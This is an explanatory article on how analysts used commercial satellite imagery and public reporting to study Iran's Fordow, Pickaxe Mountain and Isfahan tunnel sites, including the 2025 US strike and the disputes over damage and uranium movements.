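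Published accounts, including Gulf News' *Inside Iran's Fordow nuclear site* (2025), usually put Fordow's halls 80 to 90 metres below the surface. That is about ten times the cover at Natanz, though many command bunkers lie deeper. According to Asia Times, the two halls could hold up to 2,976 centrifuges, about 6 percent of the number Iran planned for Natanz.

### The Al Ghadir plan

In early 2018 Israel seized a store of Iranian nuclear documents in Tehran. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) found that the plant had begun under the code name Al Ghadir as part of the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons programme of the early 2000s. According to a 2002 schedule, construction was due to start in September 2001 and finish in March 2004. The project was already late when the schedule was drawn up, with the plant listed as 0 percent complete instead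 of the planned 10 percent.

The drawings show a centrifuge hall 250 metres long and 13 metres wide, with traps in the tunnels to absorb blast and debris if a bomb hit an entrance. The hall has about 1.1 square metres for each of the 2,976 centrifuges, close to the one square metre that Albright and Hinderstein had allowed at Natanz. One early layout had 18 cascades (groups of centrifuges connected by pipes), which Albright and colleagues estimate would have contained 3,024 centrifuges.

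Iran planned to feed the plant uranium already enriched to about 3 percent and enrich it to more than 90 percent, the level suited to bombs. One document gave an output of 45 kilograms a year of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. That much gas contains about 30 kilograms of uranium, enough for one or two weapons. Such a small plant could have supplied a weapons programme because its feed was already enriched. With natural uranium, it would have produced about 10 kilograms a year at most.

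The output figure depends on what Israeli officials told the researchers about the documents. The drawings are easier to check, and when Albright and colleagues laid them over satellite images, the tunnel entrances lined up. This is good evidence that the drawings depict Fordow, but it cannot confirm the output figure or show what Iran intended to do with the site after it reorganised the Amad Plan in 2003.

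### One set of images, two start dates

Paul Brannan, of the Institute for Science and International Security, used commercial images to work out when construction began. He published them in *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* and added a June 2006 image in *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (2009). The table also includes a June 2008 image that the Pentagon showed in 2025.

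| Date of image | What it showed |
|---|---|
| February 2000 | No tunnel entrances |
| June 2004 | Two covered tunnel entrances and a spoil heap |
| March 2005, January 2006, June 2006 | Little or no change |
| June 2007 | Large amounts of building material by the entrances; possible cement storage |
| June 2008 | Three open shafts |
| January 2009 | Much more construction and digging |
| September 2009 | Work continuing, with the entrances and a newer excavation now covered |

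Brannan concluded in November 2009 that Iran had started building the enrichment plant between June 2006 and June 2007. He thought the older tunnels were probably a military site that Iran's atomic energy organisation had later taken over. Iran similarly told the IAEA that it had built "contingency centers" because of the threat of air attack, assigned one of them to the organisation, and started on the plant in the second half of 2007. The materials visible on 19 June 2007 suggest that work on the plant began at least slightly earlier than Iran said.

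Ten years later the same institute reached a different conclusion from the same images. The IAEA had images of tunnelling from 2002 to 2004, and the seized documents, the only new evidence, connected that work with Al Ghadir. Albright and colleagues therefore dated the plant to as early as 2002. They interpreted the quiet period after 2004 as a pause in one project, whereas Brannan had taken it for a gap between two.

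The later account is probably right about the tunnels, because the drawings match them closely. It is less certain that the site's purpose stayed the same, because the military handed it over to the atomic energy organisation some time after 2003.

### How foreign governments identified the plant

On 25 September 2009, President Barack Obama and the leaders of Britain and France announced that Iran had been building a secret enrichment plant near Qom. Iran declared the plant to the IAEA that month, after realising that other governments knew about it.

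Albright and colleagues reconstruct the official American account from briefings and interviews. The United States, Britain, France and Israel had known of the site for many years but could not agree on its purpose, so they classed it as an "enigma site". In late 2007, one of the four saw construction work in satellite images and suspected a nuclear use. Another investigated and learned more, probably from human sources. By early 2009 all four were highly confident, because they had information that crews were installing infrastructure for centrifuges, such as cascade piping.

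The New York Times named a human source for the intelligence on Fordow in an article that The Irish Times reprinted as *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts that Iran pursued nuclear weapons* (2023). According to the article, Alireza Akbari, a former deputy defence minister, began giving Iran's nuclear secrets to British intelligence in 2004. In April 2008 a senior British official flew to Tel Aviv and told the Israelis what was at Fordow, and three Western officials said this intelligence came from Akbari.

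Iran executed Akbari in January 2023. It said MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had paid him nearly £2 million, and that he had also betrayed more than 100 officials. In videos on state television, Akbari described being recruited at a function at the British embassy and said he had acted out of "greed and power". In an audio message broadcast by BBC Persian, he said the confessions were coerced. His family denies that he was a spy but says many of the dates and events in the videos were correct. Britain has never acknowledged him as an agent.

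The American account and the newspaper's story are reasonably consistent. Satellite images raised a suspicion in 2007, an informant explained the site in 2008, and evidence about the equipment removed most of the doubt by early 2009. Governments would want to check one informant's claim before publicly accusing Iran, so the months between the British visit and the allies' high confidence are no reason to reject the story.

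It is harder to be sure that the informant was Akbari. Some of the newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Iran recorded his confession while holding him prisoner. The timing also casts a little doubt. Akbari had reportedly been spying since 2004 and had served as a deputy to Ali Shamkhani, who was defence minister when the ministry was due to take over the enrichment of weapon-grade uranium. One might expect him to have told Britain about Al Ghadir well before 2008, but Albright and colleagues believe that Western agencies learned of the original project only from the documents seized in 2018. Akbari may not have known about the plant, because Iran went to great lengths to keep it secret.

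### What the images could not settle

At the end of 2008, an image analyst without an informant could have seen covered portals, spoil, building materials and open shafts on a Revolutionary Guard base. The analyst could have inferred that Iran was greatly enlarging an older tunnel and that whatever went inside would need plenty of air. The need for air would have made a simple ammunition store less likely, but a command post or a weapons workshop would have fitted the evidence as well as an enrichment plant.

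The electricity supply would not have helped much. Scaling down the estimate for Natanz gives roughly 80 kilowatts for Fordow's centrifuges, and even a load ten times larger would have been unremarkable for a military bunker.

The purpose of the enrichment was even harder to determine. In autumn 2009 US officials said they did not know whether Iran had designed the plant to make weapon-grade uranium, even though they had much better information than images alone could provide. IAEA inspectors first entered the plant in late October. The piping in one hall matched Iran's claim that it would enrich uranium only to below 5 percent. In the other hall, workers were removing all the piping and cutting away rock to make more space for the equipment that feeds in the gas. The Iranians said they had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed larger ovens to heat the uranium. When the inspectors returned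 two weeks later, all the piping in that hall was gone.

Several inspectors suspected that Iran had designed the second hall for weapon-grade uranium. Highly enriched uranium has to be kept in small containers to prevent an accidental chain reaction, so a plant that starts with it needs only a small feed area. A plant that starts with natural uranium needs much larger tanks, which would not have fitted in the space the inspectors saw. The extra space was a niche in a rock wall, far too small to detect by measuring a spoil heap.

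Some evidence points the other way. An IAEA member state later obtained information, reportedly a drawing from 2007, that showed Iran planning cascades for low-enriched uranium at Fordow. Albright and colleagues think this may have been a cover story or an alternative design. The inspectors based their view on equipment they had seen, but they were still inferring Iran's plans from a hall without centrifuges. Iran added to the suspicion by declaring four different purposes for the plant between 2009 and early 2012.

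### Why underground halls need air

A tunnel needs ventilation from the start, to clear the gases from blasting and the exhaust from machinery. Crews can blow air in from the portal through a duct, but the fans need more power as the tunnel gets longer. A vertical shaft is a much shorter route to the surface. Once the site is in use, its staff need fresh air, about 10 litres a second each by ordinary office standards.

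Ventilation can also remove heat. It takes about 1,200 joules to warm a cubic metre of air by one degree. If equipment gives off P watts and the air passing through warms by T degrees, the fans must move about P/(1,200 × T) cubic metres a second. For a hall that gives off 800 kilowatts and warms the air by 10 degrees, that is about 67 cubic metres a second. At an air speed of 10 metres a second, this requires an opening nearly 3 metres across. For 80 kilowatts, the opening could be less than a metre across.

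An analyst can use the same calculation in reverse to estimate how much heat a vent could carry away. The result is only a rough guide, because builders may make a shaft larger than they need and operators may remove some of the heat with chilled water.

Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture to form toxic compounds, according to CSIS's *What Operation Midnight Hammer Means for the Future of Iran's Nuclear Ambitions*. An enrichment plant therefore also needs a way to clear contaminated air from its halls after a leak.

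Intakes and exhausts usually have separate openings so that the fans do not draw stale air back in. During construction, each opening is easy to recognise as a dark hole with a track leading to it, fresh spoil nearby and often a crane or drilling rig. A finished vent may be just a low concrete box or a grille. If the builders cover it with earth, the track may be the only obvious trace.

### How old images preserve a hidden shaft

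According to the Pentagon, the three openings in the June 2008 image of Fordow were a main exhaust shaft with a ventilation shaft on either side. Albright and Faragasso found another structure on the far side of the mountain ridge, directly above the south end of the centrifuge hall. It was visible only briefly in late 2009, while crews were installing it. Iran then covered it with earth.

To find a covered shaft, an analyst lines up an old image with a new one, using road bends, rock outcrops and other unchanged features. On a mountain, the analyst must also correct for the satellite's viewing angle. If the satellite looks down at 20 degrees from the vertical, a point 100 metres above the reference level appears about 36 metres from its true position on the map. This offset is many times the width of a shaft, so the analyst needs an accurate terrain model.

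After the 2025 strike, the Open Source Centre, a research group, built a 3D model of Fordow. Israel Hayom's *Images reveals devastation at Iran's most protected nuclear site* (2025) reports that the bomb holes matched structures visible in construction photographs from 2009. Albright and Faragasso found a similar match by laying the seized drawings over old and new satellite images.

### Fifteen years of study and 12 bombs

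The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency specialises in deeply buried targets. In his *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer*, General Dan Caine (2025), chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that in 2009 an officer of the agency saw photographs and secret intelligence about a large construction project in Iran's mountains. The officer and a colleague then studied the site, Fordow, for more than 15 years.

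The two officers tracked the digging, the discarded rock and the sources of the building materials. They also studied the shafts, the electrical and air systems, and the equipment going in and out. The discarded rock would have been particularly useful because it showed what kind of rock a bomb would have to penetrate.

Caine said the officers knew from the first days what the site was for. By early 2009, however, the allied governments were already confident that it was a centrifuge plant, so the officers probably did not have to work this out from photographs. They also concluded that no existing American weapon could destroy it, and worked on developing the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound (13.6-tonne) bomb.

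In the days before the American attack, Iran tried to protect the shafts by covering them with concrete caps. This also showed anyone watching which points Iran thought were weak. Caine said that the United States knew the caps' dimensions.

Early on 22 June 2025, American bombers dropped six bombs on each of two ventilation points. The first bomb at each point was meant to remove the cap. The next four were meant to enter the main shaft at more than 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) a second and explode inside the complex, and the sixth was a spare. At that speed, a bomb would fall 85 metres in less than 0.3 seconds, and a fuse error of a hundredth of a second would move the explosion by 3 metres.

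Satellite images taken afterwards showed two groups of three holes, so some of the 12 bombs must have followed others through the same opening. Albright and Faragasso first described the second target as an unidentified service structure. By November 2025 their institute, like the Pentagon, was calling both targets ventilation shafts. Whether the second target was a shaft matters for judging the damage, because a bomb can travel much farther down an open shaft than through solid rock.

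The United States did not strike a large white building outside the mountain that probably provided air-conditioning and backup power. In Reader Supported News' *What Satellite Images Reveal About the US Bombing of Iran's Nuclear Sites*, Joseph Rodgers of CSIS argues that this shows the planners wanted to wreck the halls rather than shut them down temporarily. Israel had taken nearly the opposite approach at Natanz nine days earlier, when it destroyed the power supply.

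### The lorries of 19 and 20 June

On 19 June, three days before the strike, the satellite company Maxar photographed 16 cargo lorries on the road to Fordow's tunnel entrance. By the next day, most had moved about a kilometre away. More lorries and several bulldozers were near the entrance, with one lorry right beside it. Many people concluded that Iran was removing uranium or equipment.

The War Zone's *Iran's Fordow Nuclear Site Likely Sealed Up Before B-2 Strikes* (2025) makes a good case for a simpler explanation, that the vehicles were there to seal the entrances with earth. Most were tipper lorries, which are better suited to moving earth than delicate equipment, and images taken after the strike showed the entrances full of earth. CSIS also found that Iran had sealed all six entrances before the attack. The earth would have obstructed a commando raid, which Israel had reportedly told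 Washington it might attempt, and could have helped to contain contamination.

Iran could have removed uranium before sealing the entrances. Jeffrey Lewis, who also thought that Iran had sealed the site, pointed out that if lorries could work there in daylight, other lorries could have carried uranium away. Albright and Faragasso raise the possibility that Iran was instead bringing valuable items in because it thought Fordow was invulnerable.

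Moving uranium out might have been very hard to spot. Iran's whole stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, held at several sites, was about 440 kilograms, which a few lorries could have carried even in heavy containers. The 16 lorries are therefore good evidence of earth-moving but almost no evidence of where the uranium was.

### How badly the bombs damaged Fordow

President Donald Trump said the strikes had obliterated the site. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested they had set Iran's nuclear programme back only by months, according to CBS News (2025). On 29 June Grossi, the IAEA's head, said the damage was not total and Iran could resume enrichment within months, according to the Greek news site Newsbomb. In September the IAEA said it expected Fordow to have suffered "very significant damage".

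Some of these statements are about Fordow and others are about the whole programme, so they conflict less than they seem to. Iran could have lost every centrifuge at Fordow and still have had enough uranium and spare centrifuges to resume enrichment elsewhere within months.

Accounts differ on where the bombs exploded. Caine said most of the damage came from blast and pressure rushing through the open tunnels. But in August a Defense Department official told the New York Times that the bombs had probably not entered the centrifuge chambers and that the plan had relied on shock waves, according to Iran International (2025). Blast can travel far through a tunnel, whereas a shock wave weakens quickly as it spreads through rock.

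Caine said all the bombs had hit their aim points and exploded, but he based his account of the damage inside on modelling, not direct evidence, and left the formal assessment to the intelligence agencies. Decker Eveleth, a satellite imagery specialist quoted in Aaj News' *Satellite images indicate severe damage to Fordow*, said the hall was too deep for anyone to judge the damage from images.

Heavy damage is still the most likely outcome. Centrifuges are delicate enough to break when they lose power suddenly, so a strong shock could have wrecked many of them even if no bomb reached the hall. How many survived is unknown.

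### Fordow since the strike

Iran began work at the bomb holes within a week. On 29 June 2025 satellites photographed an excavator and a conveyor removing soil near one of them, according to Israel Hayom's *Satellite images reveal Iran attempting to regain access to Fordo nuclear facility*. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Iran Update* reports that by mid-July crews had built new access roads and covered the craters with soil. One expert thought Iran had reached the eastern tunnel entrance, but it was unclear whether anyone could get inside.

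The work was limited. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, think the crews were probably assessing the damage. By 2 November 2025 the machinery was gone, both shafts were full of soil and the tunnel entrances were still blocked. Iran would have to repair or replace the ventilation system to restart the plant, so new work on the ridge would be one of the clearest signs that it was trying.

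Images that the American company Vantor took in late June 2026 showed earth still blocking the entrances and obstacles on the roads leading to them, according to Al Jazeera's Arabic news site (2026). The plant was therefore probably not operating, but the images do not show whether the halls were empty. Iran might leave the earth in place because the plant is beyond repair, or to protect something inside.

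The IAEA cannot say which, because Iran still bars its inspectors. In September the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to cooperate, according to Gulf News' *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran's deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). The IAEA has been unable to verify the location or condition of Iran's enriched uranium, and some may still be at Fordow.

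## Pickaxe Mountain and the Isfahan tunnels, 2020 to 2026

American bombers hit Fordow in June 2025 but did not strike a newer tunnel complex about 2 kilometres south of Natanz. Its Persian name is Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, and English-language reports usually call it Pickaxe Mountain. Analysts followed the digging on commercial images almost from the start, so they have a much fuller record of it than they had of Fordow. After six years they can describe the roads, fences and portals in detail, but they do not know what is inside. They are also unsure what is in the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran probably keeps much of its highly enriched uranium.

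### From an explosion to four portals

In July 2020 an explosion destroyed the workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear programme, announced an underground replacement that year, according to CSIS. Crews started work in late 2020. By January 2021, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian were certain where the tunnel entrances were (*Update on Natanz*, 2021).

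Albright and Burkhard (2022) reported in *Imagery Update* that the old workshop could have assembled about 8,000 centrifuges a year. Iran has not acknowledged any plan for the new site other than assembling centrifuges. That work requires no uranium, and the Associated Press reported in *Iranian nuclear site being built deep underground poses a new challenge* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) that Iran would have to declare the site to the IAEA only if it meant to bring uranium in.

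Albright and Burkhard (2025), in *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes*, note that a rule called Code 3.1 requires Iran to give the IAEA design information for an enrichment plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran refuses to apply the rule. In early 2022 a Western intelligence official told Albright and Burkhard's organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security, that there was strong reason to believe Iran was building an enrichment plant at Pickaxe Mountain. Government experts repeated this judgement that summer but offered no concrete evidence.

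Inspectors could determine what is happening at the site, but Iran has never let them in. After the 2023 report, Iran's nuclear chief said that his country would cooperate with inspectors on new activities, according to Newsday. In September 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian said, correctly, that satellite images were not enough to determine what was happening there, and called for inspectors to check the site, although his government was keeping them out.

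By autumn 2022 the complex had four portals, two on the east side of the mountain and two on the west. Satellite images from November 2021, May 2022 and October 2022 showed water flowing out of the main eastern portal, which revealed a problem deep in the rock that satellites could not see directly. In 2025 that portal was still the only one of the four that crews had not substantially reinforced, so the water had probably delayed them.

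### Measuring a heap of spoil

Analysts could estimate the extent of tunnelling by measuring three large spoil heaps, two west of the mountain and one to the east. Each portal at Pickaxe Mountain is 6 metres wide and 8 metres high. Digging a hypothetical 1-kilometre tunnel with those dimensions and a flat roof would remove 48,000 cubic metres of solid rock.

The analyst first traces the outline of the heap on a sharp image to get its area, then estimates its average height. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a shadow on level ground is as long as the object is high, so the shadow gives the height of the heap's crest. The average height can be much lower than this. For a cone, it is only a third of the peak height. A pair of images taken from different angles is better because it gives heights all over the heap. If the area is 9,000 square metres and the average height is 8 metres,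 the heap contains 72,000 cubic metres.

Rock expands when it is broken, so the analyst divides the heap's volume by a "bulking factor" of 1.5 and gets 48,000 cubic metres of space underground. Dividing that by the hall's height gives the floor area. A hall 8 metres high would have 6,000 square metres of floor, nearly twice as much as the centrifuge hall in the Fordow drawings. But the analyst usually has to guess the height, and a 5-metre ceiling would raise the estimate to 9,600 square metres.

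Crews rarely leave the heap undisturbed. The table shows what an analyst using a factor of 1.5 would conclude about the same kilometre of tunnel in five situations.

| What happened to the spoil | Volume measured (m³) | Tunnel length inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Crews left it in a heap | 72,000 | 1,000 m |
| Lorries packed it down until it took up only 30 percent more space than solid rock | 62,400 | about 870 m |
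| Crews spread it over four times the area, and the analyst measured the depth as 1.5 m instead of 2 m | 54,000 | 750 m |
| Crews used 20,000 m³ for roads and for covering portals | 52,000 | about 720 m |
| Crews added 15,000 m³ from road cuttings and portal trenches | 87,000 | about 1,210 m |

Spreading the heap makes its volume much harder to estimate because a small error in height applies to a larger area. An error of half a metre is 6 percent of the height of an 8-metre heap, but 25 percent of the depth of a 2-metre layer. The analyst also needs to know the shape of the ground beneath. If crews tipped the spoil into a gully, part of the volume is below the level the analyst takes as the base.

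Most of these problems arose at Pickaxe Mountain. Crews built long extensions to some of the portals and covered them with rock and soil, and in 2026 they flattened some heaps and carted spoil away. In 2022 one of the western heaps grew considerably while crews were digging a new portal next to it. Albright and Burkhard thought the heap's size and colour suggested tunnelling deeper in the mountain, though they accepted that the new portal could explain it. An analyst can avoid some of the errors by measuring the heaps in every available image and adding up the growth, so that later removals do not reduce the total. This works only if the images are frequent enough to show the rock before crews remove it.

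### How much rock lies overhead

Analysts can estimate the size of a hall from its spoil, but to estimate its depth they need the elevations of the portals and the ridge. Noon Post puts the portals at 1,445 and 1,512 metres above sea level and the ridge at about 1,590 metres. Under the ridge, a level tunnel from the lower portal would have about 145 metres of rock above its floor, and one from the higher portal about 78 metres. The rock above a hall's ceiling would be thinner by the height of the hall.

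The tunnels may not be level. A tunnel that slopes down at 5 percent gains 20 metres of cover over 400 metres. If one tunnel connects the lower and higher portals, it has to climb 67 metres inside the mountain, and the hall could be at any level in between. The hall may not be directly below the highest point of the ridge.

The two best-known estimates of the halls' depth differ. In 2023 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research group, put it at 80 to 100 metres. The Institute for Science and International Security had concluded in January 2022 that the halls would be deeper than Fordow's, and suggested that they could be deeper than the center's later range. The estimates may differ because the portals are at different elevations. Calculating from the higher portal gives a depth close to the center's figure, while calculating from the lower one gives a depth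 much greater than Fordow's.

CSIS objects that estimates of 80 to 100 metres rely on the volume of spoil, which is the same whether a crew digs up, down or on the level. That is a sound objection to using spoil alone, but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told the Associated Press that it had also used other satellite data, which may have included terrain heights. Others have since repeated its figure without the reasoning behind it. DW, the German broadcaster, attributes the figure to the Institute for Science and International Security, so a reader could easily think that two groups had reached it independently.

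The Irish Times' *Suspected Iranian nuclear site may be beyond Trump’s reach* (2026) gives a much larger figure that is almost certainly a mistake. It cites the institute as saying that the chambers are about 2,000 feet (610 metres) deeper under granite than Fordow's. That would put them roughly 700 metres down and more than 500 metres below the lower portal, so the access tunnel would have to be over 5 kilometres long even on a steep 10 percent slope. The number probably came from the difference in height between the two summits, which is about 650 metres. The Jerusalem Post reports the institute's figures as 1,608 metres above sea level at Pickaxe Mountain and about 960 metres at Fordow. A taller mountain leaves room for deeper chambers, but its height above sea level does not show how much rock covers them.

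The GBU-57 bomb can reportedly penetrate 60 metres before it explodes. If the hall is 80 metres deep, a second bomb through the same hole might come close to it, although granite would probably stop a bomb sooner than soil would. At 145 metres, a second bomb would have little chance. CSIS suggests that the Pentagon might prefer to collapse the entrances with cruise missiles. Iran seems to have prepared for this by building the portals with a U-shaped bend that would keep a missile from flying straight in.

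### The older tunnels next door

The same perimeter wall encloses a smaller tunnel complex under a neighbouring peak. The Institute for Science and International Security found it in satellite images in 2007. Its researchers thought that Iran might fear for the shallow halls at Natanz and want a safe place to store nuclear items, according to Arms Control Wonk (2007). Iran has never explained the tunnels and refused to let the IAEA visit them in 2007 or later.

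The site appeared dormant for more than a decade. Activity slowly resumed around 2020, and from September 2023 crews overhauled security around the two entrances, adding guard buildings, movable roadblocks and an extension with alcoves at the upper entrance. In August 2025, two months after the bombing of Fordow, they laid thick concrete slabs over the entrances and covered them with soil, as Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso describe in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*. The lower entrance seems to have been usable until the middle of that month. A tipper lorry stood outside it on 29 August, and by the next day dirt blocked the entrance.

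These researchers ask whether Iran moved enriched uranium from Natanz into the older tunnels during the June war. Their most specific evidence is an image from about nine in the morning on 18 June, four days before the American strike, which shows a lorry leaving the area. The lorry does not look like a flatbed or a tipper, so it was probably not there to move earth. But the image does not show what it carried or whether it had been inside the tunnels. Iran buried the entrances, which suggests that it had something to protect, but that could have been spare machinery rather than uranium.

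### Digging or fitting out

Analysts disagreed about what Iran did at the main complex after the June war. CSIS reported in October 2025 that construction had sped up. *Inside the Discovery of New Activity at Pickaxe Mountain* (Taddonio, 2025) reports that The Washington Post and the PBS programme Frontline also found more construction, including fortified entrances and continued tunnelling. Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, confirmed that Iran was still using the site.

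Albright and colleagues thought Iran was finishing a project it had begun long before the war, not expanding or accelerating it. They had supplied analysis for the Post's article but complained that its headline and opening exaggerated the change. Construction materials near the eastern portals, partly on top of the spoil heap, suggested that the crews were completing the interior and doing little new digging.

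The two groups relied on a few sharp images from particular days. CSIS's later study is more useful for judging the pace of work because it covers the site at regular intervals from 2020 to summer 2026. It uses Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical images of five points around the site and the roads between them.

A single radar image is grainy because the echoes from many small stones within one pixel strengthen or cancel each other at random. This noise, called speckle, can make unchanged desert look brighter or darker from one pass to the next, so subtracting one image from another is not enough to identify real changes. Analysts usually reduce speckle by averaging. If the noise in each image is independent, it falls with the square root of the number of images, so averaging 25 images cuts it to a fifth. With one satellite passing every 12 days, collecting that many takes ten months.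 Analysts can instead average the pixels along a stretch of road, which is faster but loses detail. Both approaches suit changes that last for months, such as a new wall or a season of heavy traffic, but are nearly useless for detecting a single convoy.

CSIS divided the record into three phases.

| Period | What the satellites recorded | What CSIS inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to April 2024 | Large changes across the site, with much newly bared soil | Heavy construction, including new roads |
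| April 2024 to January 2026 | Less change, apart from some in late 2025 | Consolidation |
| From January 2026 | Stronger radar returns on every road at once and near the portals, with less bare soil | Heavier use, building inside the mountain and reinforcement outside |

The second phase partly supports Albright and colleagues, because the months after the war fell in a comparatively quiet period. CSIS found changes in late 2025, but the large surge came only in the new year.

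CSIS checked the radar results against a sharp Airbus image from 9 July 2026 and a Satellogic image from a month later. The images showed new concrete on the roads and around the portals, stronger entrances than in September 2025, and smaller spoil heaps. Nothing had changed at the Natanz enrichment complex, 2 kilometres away, so rain or a fault in the satellite data is unlikely to have caused the apparent surge.

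The evidence for traffic is a little weaker than the evidence for construction. Sentinel-1 cannot distinguish individual lorries, and CSIS lists vehicles, materials and compacted ground among the things that might strengthen the radar echo. Smooth concrete can reflect a radar pulse away from the satellite and look dark, so some of the brighter returns may have come from walls, barriers and parked machinery. CSIS is also inconsistent about the amount of road activity in 2026. In one place it reports the most in the site's history, and in another only the most since the initial construction.

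The evidence for a shift from digging to fitting out is stronger, because sharp images from a different group also support it. In February 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security reported fresh concrete over a western entrance and a new reinforced structure at an eastern one. Over the previous two months, smaller vehicles and vehicles with closed roofs had also appeared near the entrances. Digging mainly requires open lorries to carry rock, while closed ones are more useful for cables, ducts and equipment that has to stay dry, so the institute thought Iran might be equipping the interior.

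### The claim that Iran moved centrifuges in

In summer 2026 the press reported an Israeli intelligence claim that Iran had moved centrifuges and centrifuge parts into Pickaxe Mountain the previous autumn. According to DW, the Wall Street Journal first reported the claim in June and put the number in the "thousands". Israel has not published its evidence. On 21 July President Trump said that the United States would hit the area "pretty soon".

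Iran may well have had centrifuges to move. Before the 2025 war, Iran made centrifuges without IAEA monitoring, and nobody outside the country knows how many it had built but not installed. After the bombing of Natanz and Fordow, a deep tunnel that no one had attacked would have been an obvious place to store them.

A rough calculation shows why satellites could have missed the transfer. If Iran moved 3,000 centrifuges, with 20 in each lorry, it would have needed 150 deliveries, or fewer than two a day over three months. A kilometre of tunnel produces about 6,000 lorry loads of spoil, and the crews at Pickaxe Mountain were also bringing in concrete and steel. If each delivery took half an hour outside the portal, and a satellite took one sharp image a day at a random moment in a ten-hour working day, it would photograph about one delivery in 20, or seven or eight in total. Each would look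 like an ordinary closed lorry at a building site. If Iran made the deliveries at night, the satellite would photograph none of them.

CSIS could neither support nor refute the claim, but thought the complex was probably not yet ready to enrich uranium because construction was continuing, security inside the site had not increased and only construction vehicles were visible. These are good reasons to doubt that centrifuges were running, but much weaker reasons to doubt that they were stored there, since an unfinished tunnel can hold crates of centrifuges. The closed-roof vehicles the institute noted don't add much support for the Israeli claim either, because they appeared in the winter, after the supposed transfer, and could have been carrying fittings for the tunnel.

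The utilities better indicate whether the plant could operate. In February the institute could identify only one probable ventilation shaft, with power lines, and doubted that this was enough for enrichment. But builders can hide a shaft under soil, as Iran did at Fordow, so analysts would have to review the construction images before concluding that there was only one.

At the beginning of March 2026, an attacker, presumably Israel, hit a vehicle outside the site, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by WHMI. The strike may mean that the attacker also thought the traffic mattered. The attacker may have known what or who was in the vehicle, but the public does not. In July, Al Majalla's *Iran's nuclear fortress in America's crosshairs* reported that Iran had denied any nuclear activity at the mountain. The Israeli claim is plausible, but the public images provide very little evidence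 for or against it.

### The Isfahan tunnels

About 120 kilometres away, at Isfahan, Iran dug tunnels in about 2005 under a mountain near its uranium conversion plant. It told the IAEA that they would protect sensitive materials and equipment from attack and could house small-scale conversion work. IAEA inspectors have visited these tunnels, but not the ones near Natanz. According to Albright and colleagues, the Isfahan tunnels probably held a large part of Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the war began in June 2025.

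The United States fired cruise missiles at the three entrances to these tunnels instead of using its heaviest bombs. The extent of the damage inside is unknown. Albright and colleagues asked the Pentagon which warhead the missiles carried, because some newer warheads could have done serious damage underground, but got no answer.

Iran probably regained access through the northern entrance within days. It blocked that entrance again for several weeks while crews rebuilt it, and had removed most of the soil by about 22 July. In the autumn, crews put two thick barriers in front of the portal so that a missile could not fly straight in and vehicles had to follow a curved road around a building. They also cleared soil from the middle entrance. *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2026) describes the start of the next change in late January, and the Institute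 for Science and International Security reported the result in early February.

| Date of image or report | Northern entrance | Middle entrance | Southern entrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | Apparently open, behind two barriers | Cleared of soil, but no open door seen | Filled with soil |
| 29 January 2026 | Apparently open | Crews apparently burying it again | Crews apparently burying it again |
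| Early February 2026 | Filled with soil | Unrecognisable under soil | Unrecognisable under soil |

This record shows in detail who could drive in and when, but almost nothing about the uranium. In November 2025, Albright and colleagues interpreted the new barriers and frequent traffic at the northern entrance as signs that the site was operating or soon would be, and that it might contain something extremely valuable. Less than three months later, Iran filled that entrance with soil. Iran may have changed its plans because it expected another attack, or the earlier work may have been preparation for storage.

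Uranium is especially hard to track because it takes up so little space. The 440 kilograms would be part of about 650 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which as a solid takes up roughly 130 litres, less than a bathtub. The small, separate containers need much more room, but a short stretch of existing tunnel would still be enough. Iran would not have to dig anything new or supply much electricity, and the store would give off too little heat to help detect it. Analysts can learn something about an enrichment hall by measuring spoil, vents and power lines, but they would learn almost nothing about a store like this.

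In November 2025 the IAEA assessed that Iran had not removed the enriched uranium from Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz. The agency was relying on satellite images, and Iran could still have moved uranium between buildings or tunnels within a site. The northern entrance at Isfahan was also usable for much of the seven months between the war and February 2026, and Iran could have moved the whole stock out in that time or brought more in from elsewhere.

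Burying the entrances made it easier to detect material being removed from the tunnels. To take anything out after early February, Iran would have to dig through the soil at one of the three known portals, and satellites would very probably photograph the excavator or the fresh earth. Watching the portals helps track the uranium only if it was inside when the crews sealed the tunnels and the tunnels have no other exit.

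Isfahan may also contain an enrichment plant. Iran announced a new one there just before the June war without giving details, and CSIS notes that Grossi, the IAEA's head, was due to visit the underground site when the United States attacked. Albright and colleagues believe Iran was putting the plant in the tunnels. The IAEA said in November 2025 that it did not know the plant's precise location, whether it contained nuclear material, or whether the attacks had damaged it.

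### Autumn 2026 and a new site

Trump's public statements about Pickaxe Mountain in autumn 2026 were hard to reconcile. In September he said that the United States had detected activity there. On 26 November he said that "we haven't seen any real activity", though he promised to hit the site if he ordered new attacks, according to Khaama Press' *Trump Warns Iran Over Possible US Strike on Pickaxe Mountain*. He did not explain the difference. Work may have slowed in between, or he may have meant construction in September and nuclear work in November.

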